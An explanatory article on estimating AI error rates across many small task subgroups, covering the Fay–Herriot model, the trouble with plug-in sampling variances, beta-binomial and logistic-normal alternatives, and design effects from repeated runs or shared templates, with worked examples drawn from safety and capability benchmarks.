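# Estimating AI error rates across many task subgroups by shrinking both means and sampling variances

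## Subgroup error rates and the Fay–Herriot estimate

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for each subgroup, such as a task type, a topic or a segment of users, instead of reporting a single overall score. Many subgroups have only a few test results, so their measured error rates are unstable. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with counties and school districts, and the standard remedy in their field of small area estimation is the Fay–Herriot model. It combines each subgroup's own error rate with a value estimated from the other subgroups, and it gives less weight to noisier rates. In the usual form of the method, the analyst supplies the amount of noise as if it were known exactly. Joint models estimate it together with the error rates.

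### Why evaluators look at subgroups

An overall score can hide complete failure on a subgroup. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a test set with 90 items from one group of people and 10 from another. A system that gets all 90 right and all 10 wrong is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate for the smaller group. Their paper is about groups of people, such as those based on race or gender. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply the term "disaggregated evaluation" more widely, to task domains, product lines and user segments.

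Safety tests show a less extreme version of the same pattern. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, failing on 2.3% of the prompts. Its failure rate was near zero in several of the 12 risk categories, but 26% in the one where a child turns to the model in place of a therapist. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal assistants, reports that the model Muse Spark 1.2 had a low unsafe rate overall but a disproportionately high one for psychological harm.

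Krishna-Kumar and colleagues list five categories in which Claude Fable 5 failed on 26%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 7% of prompts. Developers most want figures like the 26%, but these tend to come from very few tests. The model's overall failure rate of 2.3% on 500 prompts amounts to 11 or 12 failures per run. With so few failures, the five categories could each hold at most about 17 prompts if they were equal in size.

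More testing would help, but it is expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 in API credits to run one language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, and open-ended tasks also need human graders. In one of their studies, a budget of 932 graded answers across 34 task types leaves about 27 for each. Defining subgroups by several features at once leaves even fewer answers in each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard practice as splitting the data by subgroup and analysing each part separately, and notes that this quickly leaves little data per subgroup, even with moderately large test sets.

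### Direct estimates and their noise

Suppose subgroup i has n_i test results. The share of them that are failures, y_i, is the direct estimate of its error rate. The true error rate, θ_i, is the rate that an unlimited number of tests of the same kind would show. The sampling variance, σ_i², measures how much y_i would vary if the evaluator tested the subgroup again and again on fresh samples of the same size. Its square root is the standard error. For independent pass/fail results,

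σ_i² = θ_i(1 − θ_i) / n_i.

With a true error rate of 0.10 and ten results, the sampling variance is 0.009 and the standard error is 0.095, almost as large as the rate itself. Among a hundred such subgroups, all with a true rate of 0.10, on average 35 will show no failures and 7 will show three or more. A table sorted by error rate would therefore appear to separate good subgroups from bad ones, even though their true rates are identical. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists over-interpreting extreme estimates among the hazards of subgroup analysis in clinical trials.

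The same arithmetic applies to published AI results. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 3,489 prompts covering 84 kinds of harm, or about 42 prompts per kind. Three of the models had similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates for radiological and nuclear risks ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that similar totals can hide different weaknesses. However, nearly all the models' rates in that category are multiples of 2%, which implies about 50 prompts. At a true rate of 20%, 50 prompts give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 8 points if their results are independent. The 14.4-point gap is less than twice that and is the widest among 34 categories at this level, so chance could account for much of it.

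The true error rates θ_i may still differ across subgroups. The between-subgroup variance, τ², measures how much they differ after accounting for any known features that predict them. The spread in a table of direct estimates reflects both τ² and the sampling variances, and the Fay–Herriot model is a way to separate the two.

### The model and its weight

The model has two lines:

y_i | θ_i ∼ N(θ_i, σ_i²)

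θ_i ∼ N(x_i′β, τ²)

In the first line, the direct estimate is normally distributed around the true error rate, with the subgroup's own sampling variance. In the second line, the true rates are normally distributed with variance τ² around a regression mean x_i′β, where x_i holds known features of the subgroup (such as an earlier model's failure rate on it) and β holds coefficients that all subgroups share. If there are no features, x_i′β is a common mean.

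Both lines of the model are approximations, and Kawano and colleagues point out that this matters most in the smallest subgroups. The first line assumes a normal distribution based on the central limit theorem, which offers little justification when there are only ten pass/fail results. The second line may misdescribe how subgroups resemble each other, and the estimates for small subgroups depend on it most. But the model's requirements are modest. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, note that it accepts any suitable direct estimate, so the evaluator can allow for an unusual sampling scheme when computing y_i, and that it needs features only of the subgroups, not of the individual test items.

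How much should the final estimate rely on the subgroup's own results? Let w be the weight on the direct estimate, so that the combined estimate is

w y_i + (1 − w) x_i′β.

Its error is w(y_i − θ_i) + (1 − w)(x_i′β − θ_i). The first part comes from sampling and has variance w²σ_i². The second comes from the subgroup's departure from the regression line and has variance (1 − w)²τ². The two are independent, so the expected squared error is

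w²σ_i² + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ_i² = (1 − w)τ², and hence

w_i = τ² / (τ² + σ_i²).

The estimate for a subgroup stays close to its direct estimate when σ_i² is much smaller than τ², and moves most of the way to the regression line when σ_i² is much larger. This movement is called shrinkage. The derivation uses only means and variances. If the two normal distributions also hold, the same formula gives the posterior mean of θ_i given y_i, with the second line of the model as the prior.

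With the best weight, the expected squared error is w_iσ_i². As Rao and Rao observe, this is much smaller than the direct estimate's σ_i² whenever w_i is well below 1. In practice the gain is somewhat smaller because the evaluator must also estimate β and τ².

### Estimating τ² from the spread of the results

Under the model, y_i varies around the regression line with total variance τ² + σ_i². The squared distance (y_i − x_i′β)², divided by that total, therefore averages 1. Over m subgroups the sum should come to m, or to m − p once the evaluator has fitted p regression coefficients to the same data. The moment estimate of τ² is the value that makes this true in the observed data:

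Σ (y_i − x_i′β̂)² / (τ² + σ_i²) = m − p.

Here β̂ is the least-squares fit with each subgroup weighted by 1/(τ² + σ_i²). Since β̂ depends on τ², the evaluator starts with a guess for τ² and updates the two in turn until they converge. This is an empirical Bayes procedure because the prior for each subgroup is estimated from the data of all the subgroups.

If every subgroup has the same sampling variance and there are no features, the equation reduces to subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the direct estimates across subgroups. For example, if each subgroup has ten results and a sampling variance of 0.00875, and the direct estimates have a variance of 0.01125, the estimate of τ² is 0.01125 − 0.00875 = 0.0025. Sampling noise then accounts for more than three quarters of the variance in the direct estimates.

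The left side of the moment equation never rises as τ² increases, so if it is already below m − p at τ² = 0, the equation has no positive solution. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) sets τ² to zero in this case. Every weight is then zero, so every subgroup receives its regression value, whatever its own results were. The leading error term w_iσ_i² is also zero, which is far too optimistic, and Datta and Ghosh warn that the usual error estimates perform poorly here. Some analysts prefer an adjusted form of maximum likelihood that always gives a positive τ². Others use a fully Bayesian analysis, which averages over the plausible values of τ² instead of picking one.

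### From James and Stein to the Census Bureau

Shrinkage is older than its use in surveys. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more normal means at once, pulling the sample means towards a common point gives a smaller total squared error on average than using them separately, whatever the true means are. The formula he published with Willard James in 1961 covers equal sampling variances. In the form that Datta and Ghosh give for a regression, the weight on the direct estimate is 1 − (m − p − 2)σ²/S, where S is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line. Since S/(m − p) estimates τ² + σ², this is very nearly the weight derived above. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the connection in 1973, when they justified the James–Stein estimator by empirical Bayes.

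Real subgroups seldom have equal variances. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot faced this problem at the US Census Bureau, which needed to estimate income per head for places with fewer than 1,000 people and had only a small sample from each. Their 1979 paper extended the James–Stein approach to unequal variances and a regression line. As Datta and Ghosh recount, y_i was the logarithm of a place's income per head, and the features were the income of the surrounding county, tax returns and housing data from the previous census. The new estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the Bureau adopted the method.

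### Three subgroups

Suppose the mean failure rate across a benchmark's subgroups is 0.10, the model uses no subgroup features, and τ² is 0.0025, so true rates typically lie about 0.05 from the mean. The sampling variance of a pass/fail rate depends on θ_i(1 − θ_i), which varies across subgroups but averages 0.10 − (0.10² + 0.0025) = 0.0875. Using this average gives each subgroup a sampling variance of 0.0875/n_i.

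| Subgroup | Failures | Direct estimate | Sampling variance | Weight | Fay–Herriot estimate | Standard error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 0.200 | 0.000875 | 0.74 | 0.174 | 0.030, 0.025 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.300 | 0.00875 | 0.22 | 0.144 | 0.094, 0.044 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0.000 | 0.00875 | 0.22 | 0.078 | 0.094, 0.044 |

B has the highest direct estimate, but after shrinkage A has the highest estimate because its rate of 0.20 is based on a hundred results. C's estimated error rate is no longer zero. Ten passes in a row are quite likely at a true error rate of 0.10, so they move C's estimate only a little below the mean.

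Shrinkage also narrows the intervals. For B, the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.12 to 0.48 before shrinkage and from 0.06 to 0.23 after. For C, the interval after shrinkage extends slightly below zero, which is impossible for an error rate, because the normal distribution fits ten pass/fail results only roughly.

These gains hold on average over subgroups, not for each one. If B's true rate were 0.30, shrinkage would have made its estimate much worse. Under the model, that is very unlikely, because 0.30 lies four standard deviations (4 × 0.05) above the mean.

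### The variances that nobody knows

Everything in the table depends on the σ_i², which the standard method treats as known. One reason is that when all subgroups have the same sampling variance σ², the direct estimates can only be used to estimate the total τ² + σ². Datta and Ghosh point out that no amount of such data can separate τ² from σ², so the analyst has to get σ² from another source, most obviously the individual results within each subgroup.

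The analyst has only estimates of the sampling variances. Kawano and colleagues write that these are typically "plugged in and treated as known". Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, also assume the variances are known, and note that in practice they are estimated from the observations within each area. Rao and Rao add that practitioners usually smooth these estimates before treating them as the true values.

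That simplification may matter little in a national survey with hundreds of responses per area, but it is riskier for an AI evaluator with ten results in a subgroup. The variance that determines how much weight those results get is calculated from the same ten results. Subgroup C had no failures, so putting its own error rate into the pass/fail formula gives a sampling variance of exactly zero and a weight of 1.

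## What goes wrong when an estimated variance is treated as known

The plug-in method ignores the sampling error in variance estimates, which is large when a subgroup has few results. Subgroup C's variance of zero is an extreme case of this common problem. Ignoring the error often does only modest harm when scores are normally distributed. It does more harm with pass/fail results, because the error in the estimated variance is correlated with the error in the estimated rate.

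### How noisy a variance estimate is

Suppose a subgroup's n_i results are independent and normally distributed, as grades on a continuous scale might be. The evaluator estimates σ_i² by taking the sample variance of the results and dividing it by n_i. For normal data, Benhamou (2018), in *A few properties of sample variance*, gives the variance of a sample variance as 2/(n_i − 1) times the square of its true value. The relative standard deviation of s_i² is therefore

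√(2/(n_i − 1)),

or 58% for seven results, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. Getting it down to 10% takes 201 results.

The errors are also lopsided. For normal data, (n_i − 1)s_i²/σ_i² follows a chi-squared distribution with n_i − 1 degrees of freedom. With seven results, one estimate in twenty is less than 0.27 times the true variance (nearly four times too small), and one in twenty is more than 2.10 times the true variance.

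Pass/fail results give even noisier variance estimates when failures are rare, because each estimate then depends on a handful of failures. At a true error rate of 0.10, Benhamou's general formula, which also covers non-normal data, gives the variance estimate a relative standard deviation of 86% for ten tests and 27% for a hundred. The plug-in variance y_i(1 − y_i)/n_i is also too small on average, by 10% for ten tests. Similarly, McGovern, Fuglstad and Wakefield (2026), in *Sampling distributions for complex design variance estimators in a Fay-Herriot model*, point out that the usual variance estimate for a complex survey tends to be too low in small samples. If analysts treat such estimates as known, their intervals can miss the true value too often.

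### From the variance to the weight and the interval

An error in s_i² changes the weight w_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²). For small errors, the relative change in the weight is about (1 − w_i) times the relative change in the variance, in the opposite direction. When a subgroup has little data, w_i is near zero, so the relative error in the weight is nearly as large as the relative error in the variance. The problem is smaller for subgroups with plenty of data, because their variance estimates are more accurate and the remaining error barely changes their weights.

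Let ŵ_i be the weight that the evaluator calculates from s_i². If s_i² is independent of y_i, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

w_iσ_i² + (ŵ_i − w_i)²(τ² + σ_i²).

The evaluator, however, reports ŵ_is_i². When s_i² is too small, the actual error rises and the reported error falls.

This example uses τ² = 0.0025 and a true sampling variance of 0.00875, as in the calculation for subgroups B and C, but the data are seven normally distributed scores. The table compares a correct variance with the two one-in-twenty errors.

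| Variance estimate | Weight | Actual standard error | Reported standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 of the true value | 0.51 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 80% |
| Correct | 0.22 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 95% |
| 2.10 times the true value | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 96% |

Overestimating the variance does almost no harm here. Underestimating it makes the estimate worse and the interval much too narrow.

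*Examining Sensitivity of Small Area Inferences to Uncertainty About Sampling Error Variances* (Bell, 2008) calculates the effect of a wrong variance estimate over a wide range of variances, taking β and τ² as known. By Bell's formula, a variance estimate that is half or double the true value adds at most an eighth to the expected squared error. An estimate that is a quarter of the true value, or four times it, can add more than half. Underestimation does more harm when the sampling variance is larger than τ², and overestimation does more when it is smaller. But a small sampling variance usually comes from a large sample, which also gives a good variance estimate, so underestimation is more likely to cause trouble. A wrong variance estimate affected the reported error more than the actual error.

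The harm is smaller when averaged over all the variance estimates that might occur. With six degrees of freedom (seven results), Bell found that the expected squared error rose by less than 10%, and that the reported error was too low by only slightly more. This should reassure an evaluator who cares about total error across a benchmark, but one who publishes an interval for each subgroup and acts on individual entries has more reason to worry, because a few subgroups will still have badly wrong intervals.

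### From the variances to τ²

Bell's calculation takes τ² as known, so it leaves out the upward bias that noisy variances s_i² cause in the estimate of τ², even if they are right on average. This bias arises because the moment equation for τ² divides each squared distance from the regression line by τ² + s_i². An s_i² that is too small raises this ratio by more than an s_i² that is too large by the same amount lowers it.

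Suppose every subgroup has seven normal scores, the same sampling variance σ² and the same true mean, so that τ² is zero. The ratio at τ² = 0 should average 1, but with estimated variances it averages 1.5. With many subgroups, solving the equation gives an estimated τ² of about 0.24σ². A subgroup with an accurate variance estimate then gets a weight of 0.19 on its direct estimate, although the correct weight is zero.

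Adding subgroups does not fix this. Tamae and Kubokawa (2018), in *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances*, observe that when the number of results per area stays bounded, an area's data cannot give a consistent estimate of its σ_i². The plug-in estimate then fails to converge to the ideal one, however many areas the analyst includes. A benchmark with 500 subgroups and few results in each gives a stable estimate of the common mean, but the variance estimate for each subgroup is still poor.

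### The three subgroups again

This example returns to pass/fail results and uses the plug-in variance y_i(1 − y_i)/n_i for A, B and C instead of the averaged value 0.0875/n_i. The mean is still 0.10 and τ² is still 0.0025.

| Subgroup | Failures | Plug-in variance | Weight | New estimate | Earlier estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 0.0016 | 0.61 | 0.161 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
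| B | 3 of 10 | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.047 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.078 | 0 |

The plug-in method treats C's clean record as exact, so its estimated error rate is zero and its 95% interval contains only zero. But a subgroup with a true error rate of 0.20 passes ten tests in a row 11% of the time, and the method would then report with certainty that it never fails.

B, by contrast, shrinks too far, because its three failures raise the plug-in variance to 2.4 times the averaged value and make its high rate look unreliable. The calculation is also inconsistent. The evaluator uses a variance of 0.021, which fits a true rate of 0.30, to conclude that the rate is about 0.12, where the variance would be half as large. A moves least because it has a hundred results.

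All three estimates go down, which is the dangerous direction in a safety evaluation because a low estimate can lead a developer not to fix a weak subgroup.

The damage is greater if the evaluator also has to estimate the mean and τ² from the same data. Take the earlier example of a hundred subgroups with ten tests each and a true error rate of 0.10, and suppose the failures are spread as the binomial distribution predicts. The 35 or so subgroups without a failure have a plug-in variance of zero, so each gets about eight times the weight of a subgroup with a single failure in the least-squares fit. Solving the moment equation gives a common mean of about 0.022 and a τ² of about 0.0013, instead of the correct 0.10 and zero. Even a subgroup that failed three of its ten tests gets an estimate below 0.04.

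Leaving out the 35 subgroups whose estimated variance is zero discards the best results, so the average error rate of the remaining subgroups, 0.15, is too high. A binomial model avoids the problem because it does not need a separate variance estimate for each subgroup.

### Why the rate and its variance err together

Skewness explains the direction of these errors. When a distribution has a long right tail, a sample with more large values than usual tends to have both a higher mean and a higher variance. *Correlation between the Sample Mean and Sample Variance* (Shanmugam, 2008) gives the general formula for their covariance, μ₃/n_i, where μ₃ is the third central moment of a single result (the average cubed deviation from the mean).

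For a pass/fail result, Lingyun Zhang, in *Covariance of Sample Mean and Sample Standard Deviation*, gives the third central moment, which in the present notation is

μ₃ = θ_i(1 − θ_i)(1 − 2θ_i).

A subgroup's observed error rate and its estimated variance are positively correlated whenever the true error rate is below one half. Subgroups that happen to fail more often than their true rate then tend to get larger estimated variances, and so smaller weights, than subgroups that happen to fail less often, which lowers the final estimates. When the true error rate is above one half, the correlation is negative and the plug-in method raises the estimates.

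When failures are rare, the estimated error rate and its estimated variance are very strongly correlated. Shanmugam's formula gives a correlation of 0.98 for ten tests at a true error rate of 0.10. Running more tests does not weaken the correlation, but it matters less because the variance estimate becomes more accurate.

Other skewed measures have the same weakness. A harm-severity score might be near zero for most answers and high for a few. If such scores followed an exponential distribution, the correlation between the sample mean and sample variance of ten results would be about 0.70.

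The sample mean and sample variance are independent only when the data are normal. Benhamou gives a proof of this result, which goes back to Geary in 1936 and Lukacs in 1942. Like the normal, other symmetric distributions have a third central moment of zero, so their sample mean and sample variance are uncorrelated, but the size of the variance estimate still carries some information about the error in the mean.

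### Correcting the reported error

Statisticians have tackled one part of the problem by adding a term to the reported error. Wang and Fuller (2003), in *The mean squared error of small area predictors constructed with estimated area variances*, derived an approximation to the expected squared error when each area has its own estimated variance. The new term is

τ⁴ Var(s_i²) / (τ² + σ_i²)³.

Louis-Paul Rivest and Nathalie Vandal published an essentially similar correction in the same year.

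For normal data, the term equals 2w_i(1 − w_i)/(n_i − 1) times the leading error w_iσ_i². Relative to the leading error, it is largest at a weight of one half, where it adds 8% for seven results, in line with Bell's averages. An evaluator has to add the term twice to the plug-in figure. One addition covers the extra error from the wrong weight, and the other corrects the leading term, which is too low on average when calculated from a noisy s_i².

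The evidence for these corrections is fairly good within the range tested. Bell reports that Wang and Fuller's error estimates performed well in many simulated cases with 8 or 17 degrees of freedom, but poorly when τ² was very small relative to the sampling variances. Rivest and Vandal tested as few as four degrees of freedom and found the largest improvements there, but in most of their cases the uncorrected formula also had little bias.

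The 2003 corrections do not change the estimates, so B's would still shrink too far and C's would still be zero. Maiti, Ren and Sinha (2014), in *Prediction Error of Small Area Predictors Shrinking Both Means and Variances*, make two separate criticisms of the standard method, that its variance estimates are poor and that its reported uncertainty ignores the error in them. In their view, the corrections address only the second.

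These corrections may also fail for the subgroups where they matter most, because the evaluator has to calculate the new term from the same s_i². In the earlier example with seven scores and a variance estimate 0.27 times the true value, the correction raises the reported squared error from 0.0012 to 0.0014, while the actual squared error is 0.0029. For C, the correction is exactly zero. The derivation also assumes that s_i² is unbiased and independent of the error in y_i, and independence fails badly when pass/fail rates are low.

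*Small Area Estimation Using Estimated Sampling Variances* (You and Chapman, 2004) shows the same weakness in real data. It compares a model with plug-in variances to one that treats the variances as unknown, using corn and soybean areas in eight Iowa counties with only three to five sample segments each. Excluding one extreme case, standard errors were about 20% larger on average in the second model. The differences were severe in three cases where a county's estimated standard error happened to be very small. The correction term did not account for all of the uncertainty from estimating the variances. The true values were unknown, so the comparison cannot show that the larger standard errors were the right size. In a second dataset, on milk spending in 43 areas with 95 to 633 observations each, the choice of model made almost no difference.

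Smoothing the variance estimates first makes the weights more stable, but the reported error can still be too low. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) attributes the remaining underestimation to the standard error formula, which doesn't account for the variances being estimated.

### Districts with no usable variance

National surveys have subgroup C's problem too. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, studied wasting (low weight for height) among young children in Zambia, using a 2018 household survey. The survey sampled small localities, called clusters, and then households within them. The variance estimate for a district depends on how much the results differ between clusters. Of the 115 districts, 3 had no data and another 24 had no estimable variance. Ten of those 24 had only one sampled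 cluster, and the other 14 had several clusters with identical results.

In most of those 14 districts, no sampled child was wasted. Chingola, for example, had no cases among 102 children in seven clusters. The national rate was 4.2%. Having no cases in the sample is far from proof that Chingola's rate is zero, because even if the rate were 2%, a sample of 102 independent children would contain no cases about one time in eight.

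The problem also occurs in household surveys. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes a survey in which the variance estimate was missing, zero or close to zero for 12 of 300 areas. McGovern and colleagues found that 127 of 300 areas in Kenya's 2022 survey had fewer than five sampled clusters, including six with none. A very unreliable variance estimate can therefore affect many more areas than a missing or near-zero one.

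Wakefield and colleagues tested the effect on intervals by simulating 1,000 surveys with Zambia's geography. They calculated 80% intervals from the direct estimates, before any shrinkage. Coverage was worst, and varied most between districts, when they left the failed variances alone. This is partly due to the set-up, since they gave districts with failed variances intervals of zero width. But coverage was still below 80% when they repaired the failed variances, and reached 80% only in further simulations with larger samples.

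A failed variance estimate can also change a ranking. In the district of Lavushimanda, 2 of 22 children in one cluster and 3 of 33 in the other were wasted. Both rates are exactly one in eleven, so the estimated variance was zero. Wakefield and colleagues first treated all such districts as having no data and predicted their rates from the other districts. This gave Lavushimanda an estimated rate of 5.1%, a rank of 35th, and a 22% chance of being among the worst fifth of districts. After they repaired the variance by adding a small amount of artificial data, its estimated rate rose to 7.4%, its rank to 7th, and its chance of being among the worst fifth to 90%.

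## Pass/fail tests, repeated runs and related prompts

When pass/fail results are independent, their sampling variance doesn't need a separate model. The variance is θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i, which depends only on the error rate θ_i and the number of tests n_i, so estimating the error rate also gives an estimate of the variance. The formula fails for many AI evaluations, usually because several results share a prompt or template and so aren't independent. The evaluator must then also estimate the design effect, and a few results from one subgroup are not enough to estimate it well.

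### The beta-binomial model

Zero-width intervals like subgroup C's are a risk in small benchmark categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the FrontierMath benchmark divides about 300 hard mathematics problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

The beta-binomial model works with the counts directly. If f_i is the number of failures in subgroup i,

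f_i | θ_i ∼ Binomial(n_i, θ_i)

θ_i ∼ Beta(a, b)

The beta distribution, with parameters a and b, covers only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ = a/(a + b) and its variance is τ² = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). In the running example μ is 0.10 and τ² is 0.0025, so a + b + 1 = 0.09/0.0025 = 36. This gives a = 3.5 and b = 31.5.

After f_i failures in n_i tests, the posterior distribution of θ_i is Beta(a + f_i, b + n_i − f_i), with mean

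(a + f_i) / (a + b + n_i).

The prior therefore counts as much as 35 earlier tests with 3.5 failures.

| Subgroup | Failures | Posterior | Estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Fay–Herriot standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | Beta(23.5, 111.5) | 0.174 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| B | 3 of 10 | Beta(6.5, 38.5) | 0.144 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| C | 0 of 10 | Beta(3.5, 41.5) | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.044 |

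These estimates are the same as the Fay–Herriot estimates that used the averaged variance 0.0875/n_i, because both methods give the direct estimate the same weight. In the beta-binomial model that weight is n_i/(n_i + a + b). The Fay–Herriot weight with the averaged variance reduces to the same expression because, for any beta prior, dividing the average of θ(1 − θ) by τ² gives exactly a + b.

The uncertainties differ because the beta-binomial model ties each subgroup's uncertainty to its own likely rate. A and B probably have above-average error rates, so their results are noisier than average and their posteriors are wider. C's 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.17, without the impossible negative values that the normal approximation gave. B's runs from 0.06 to 0.26, whereas its Fay–Herriot interval ended at 0.23.

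The evaluator can estimate a and b by maximising the likelihood of all the counts. In the earlier example of a hundred subgroups with identical true rates of 0.10, the plug-in method estimated the common mean as about 0.022. The beta-binomial likelihood gives 0.10, because when the observed rates show no spread beyond sampling noise, the estimated mean is total failures divided by total tests.

A fully Bayesian version gives a and b prior distributions of their own. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write out such a model and fit it to an image benchmark. They also show how much the prior can matter with a small example in which two models have the same true accuracy on two tasks, and model B is better by 2.5 percentage points on a third task with only 200 questions. A bootstrap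 interval for the overall difference includes zero, while the hierarchical model's interval excludes it. But the prior is worth 4,000 questions per task and is centred on 50% accuracy for model A and 52.5% for model B, so it favoured model B before any data were included. An evaluator should check how many tests a + b is worth before trusting the shrunken estimates.

### Why a separate variance prior does not fit

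A joint model gives the sampling variances their own prior, usually independent of the error rates. Such a prior is misspecified for independent pass/fail tests, because a subgroup with error rate θ_i and n_i tests must have sampling variance σ_i² = θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i. The prior spreads its probability over pairs of rate and variance that cannot occur, such as an error rate of 0.01 with the variance of a rate of 0.30.

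Using a normal model for pass/fail data also counts the data twice. The model treats s_i² as evidence independent of y_i, but in pass/fail data s_i² is a function of y_i. Once we know that B failed three of ten tests, its estimated variance adds no information.

Smoothing the variances reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model moves each plug-in variance halfway towards the average of 0.00875. B's variance falls from 0.021 to 0.015 and C's rises from 0 to 0.0044. Their weights become 0.14 and 0.36, although both subgroups have ten tests and should have a weight of 0.22. The estimates are 0.129 for B and 0.064 for C. Both are still below the beta-binomial values, because B's bad record gets too little weight and C's clean record gets too much.

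### The logistic-normal alternative

Some hierarchical models keep the binomial line and replace the beta prior with a normal distribution for the log-odds of failure:

log(θ_i/(1 − θ_i)) ∼ N(x_i′β, ω²).

Here ω² is the between-subgroup variance on the log-odds scale, so it is not comparable with τ². The sampling variance is still determined by the rate. The logistic-normal model makes it easy to add features, several levels of grouping, or correlations between subgroups. Its posterior has no closed form, so the evaluator has to compute it numerically, usually by simulation.

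For one subgroup level and no features, the beta-binomial model is simpler to explain and check. For anything more complicated, the choice may depend on computation. The UK AI Security Institute tool described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses the logistic-normal form for pass/fail scores because it was computationally more reliable than the beta-binomial.

### Repeated runs and shared templates

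The binomial formula holds even when prompts in a subgroup vary in difficulty, as long as the evaluator draws prompts at random and tests each one once. The results are then independent, each with failure probability θ_i. The formula does not hold when results share a source, such as two runs of one prompt or two prompts from one template, because the model is more likely to fail on one if it fails on the other.

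Call each group of related results a cluster. Suppose a subgroup has J clusters with k results each, so n_i = Jk. Each cluster has its own failure probability. These probabilities average θ_i and have variance ρθ_i(1 − θ_i), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if all clusters are equally hard, and 1 if the model always passes or always fails within each cluster. The sampling variance has one part from the choice of clusters and another from the results within them:

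σ_i² = ρθ_i(1 − θ_i)/J + (1 − ρ)θ_i(1 − θ_i)/(Jk)

= [θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The last factor is the design effect, which is the true sampling variance divided by what the variance would be if the results were independent. Dividing n_i by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For example, if a subgroup has 8 templates with 5 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 results carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. At an error rate of 0.10, the binomial formula gives a variance of 0.00225, but the correct variance is 0.00675. With τ² = 0.0025, the weight on the direct estimate should be 0.27, but an evaluator who ignores the templates would use 0.53, about twice as much.

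More runs help only up to a point, because each cluster is worth at most 1/ρ independent results, however large k becomes. At ρ = 0.5, the eight templates together are worth at most 16 independent results, so the evaluator would do better to write new templates.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulate an AI agent attempting 20 tasks 20 times each, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while grouping the runs by task gives 0.073. With more runs per task, the first figure keeps shrinking but the second levels off, because the agent has still attempted only 20 tasks.

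They also distinguish the error rate on exactly these prompts from the error rate on prompts of the same kind in general. For the first, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, so only the second part of the variance remains. In the example with 8 templates, this reduces the variance from 0.0068 to 0.0011. The larger figure applies here because θ_i covers unlimited tests of the same kind. A developer who wants to know whether a new version does better on a fixed regression suite could reasonably use the smaller one.

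### How strong the correlation is in practice

The intraclass correlation ρ varies widely depending on what the results share. Qiu (2026) measured it on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. GSM-Symbolic fills templates of school mathematics questions with different names and numbers. For a small mathematics model, ρ between results on variants of the same template was about 0.74. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, the median ρ, here the share of variance between repositories, was only 0.034.

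The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The usual 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

Repeated runs of an agent can also be strongly correlated. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. When this happens, ρ is close to 1, and ten attempts at a task provide little more information than one.

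Milletarì and Kundu also report results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks for agents. In its booking scenario, an open-weight model had a pass rate of 0.534 on 104 tasks, with a standard error of 0.033. If each task was run 20 times, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.4 and a design effect of about 9. The 2,080 runs would then estimate the pass rate about as precisely as 230 independent runs.

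ρ depends on both the model and how the tests were built, so an evaluator cannot reuse a value from just any benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. Much of this correlation came from differences in task difficulty, since the median ρ fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for how many other systems solved each task.

### Eight templates give seven degrees of freedom

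An evaluator can estimate the variance of a clustered subgroup without knowing ρ. If ȳ_j is the failure rate in cluster j, the estimate is

s_i² = Σ_j (ȳ_j − y_i)² / [J(J − 1)].

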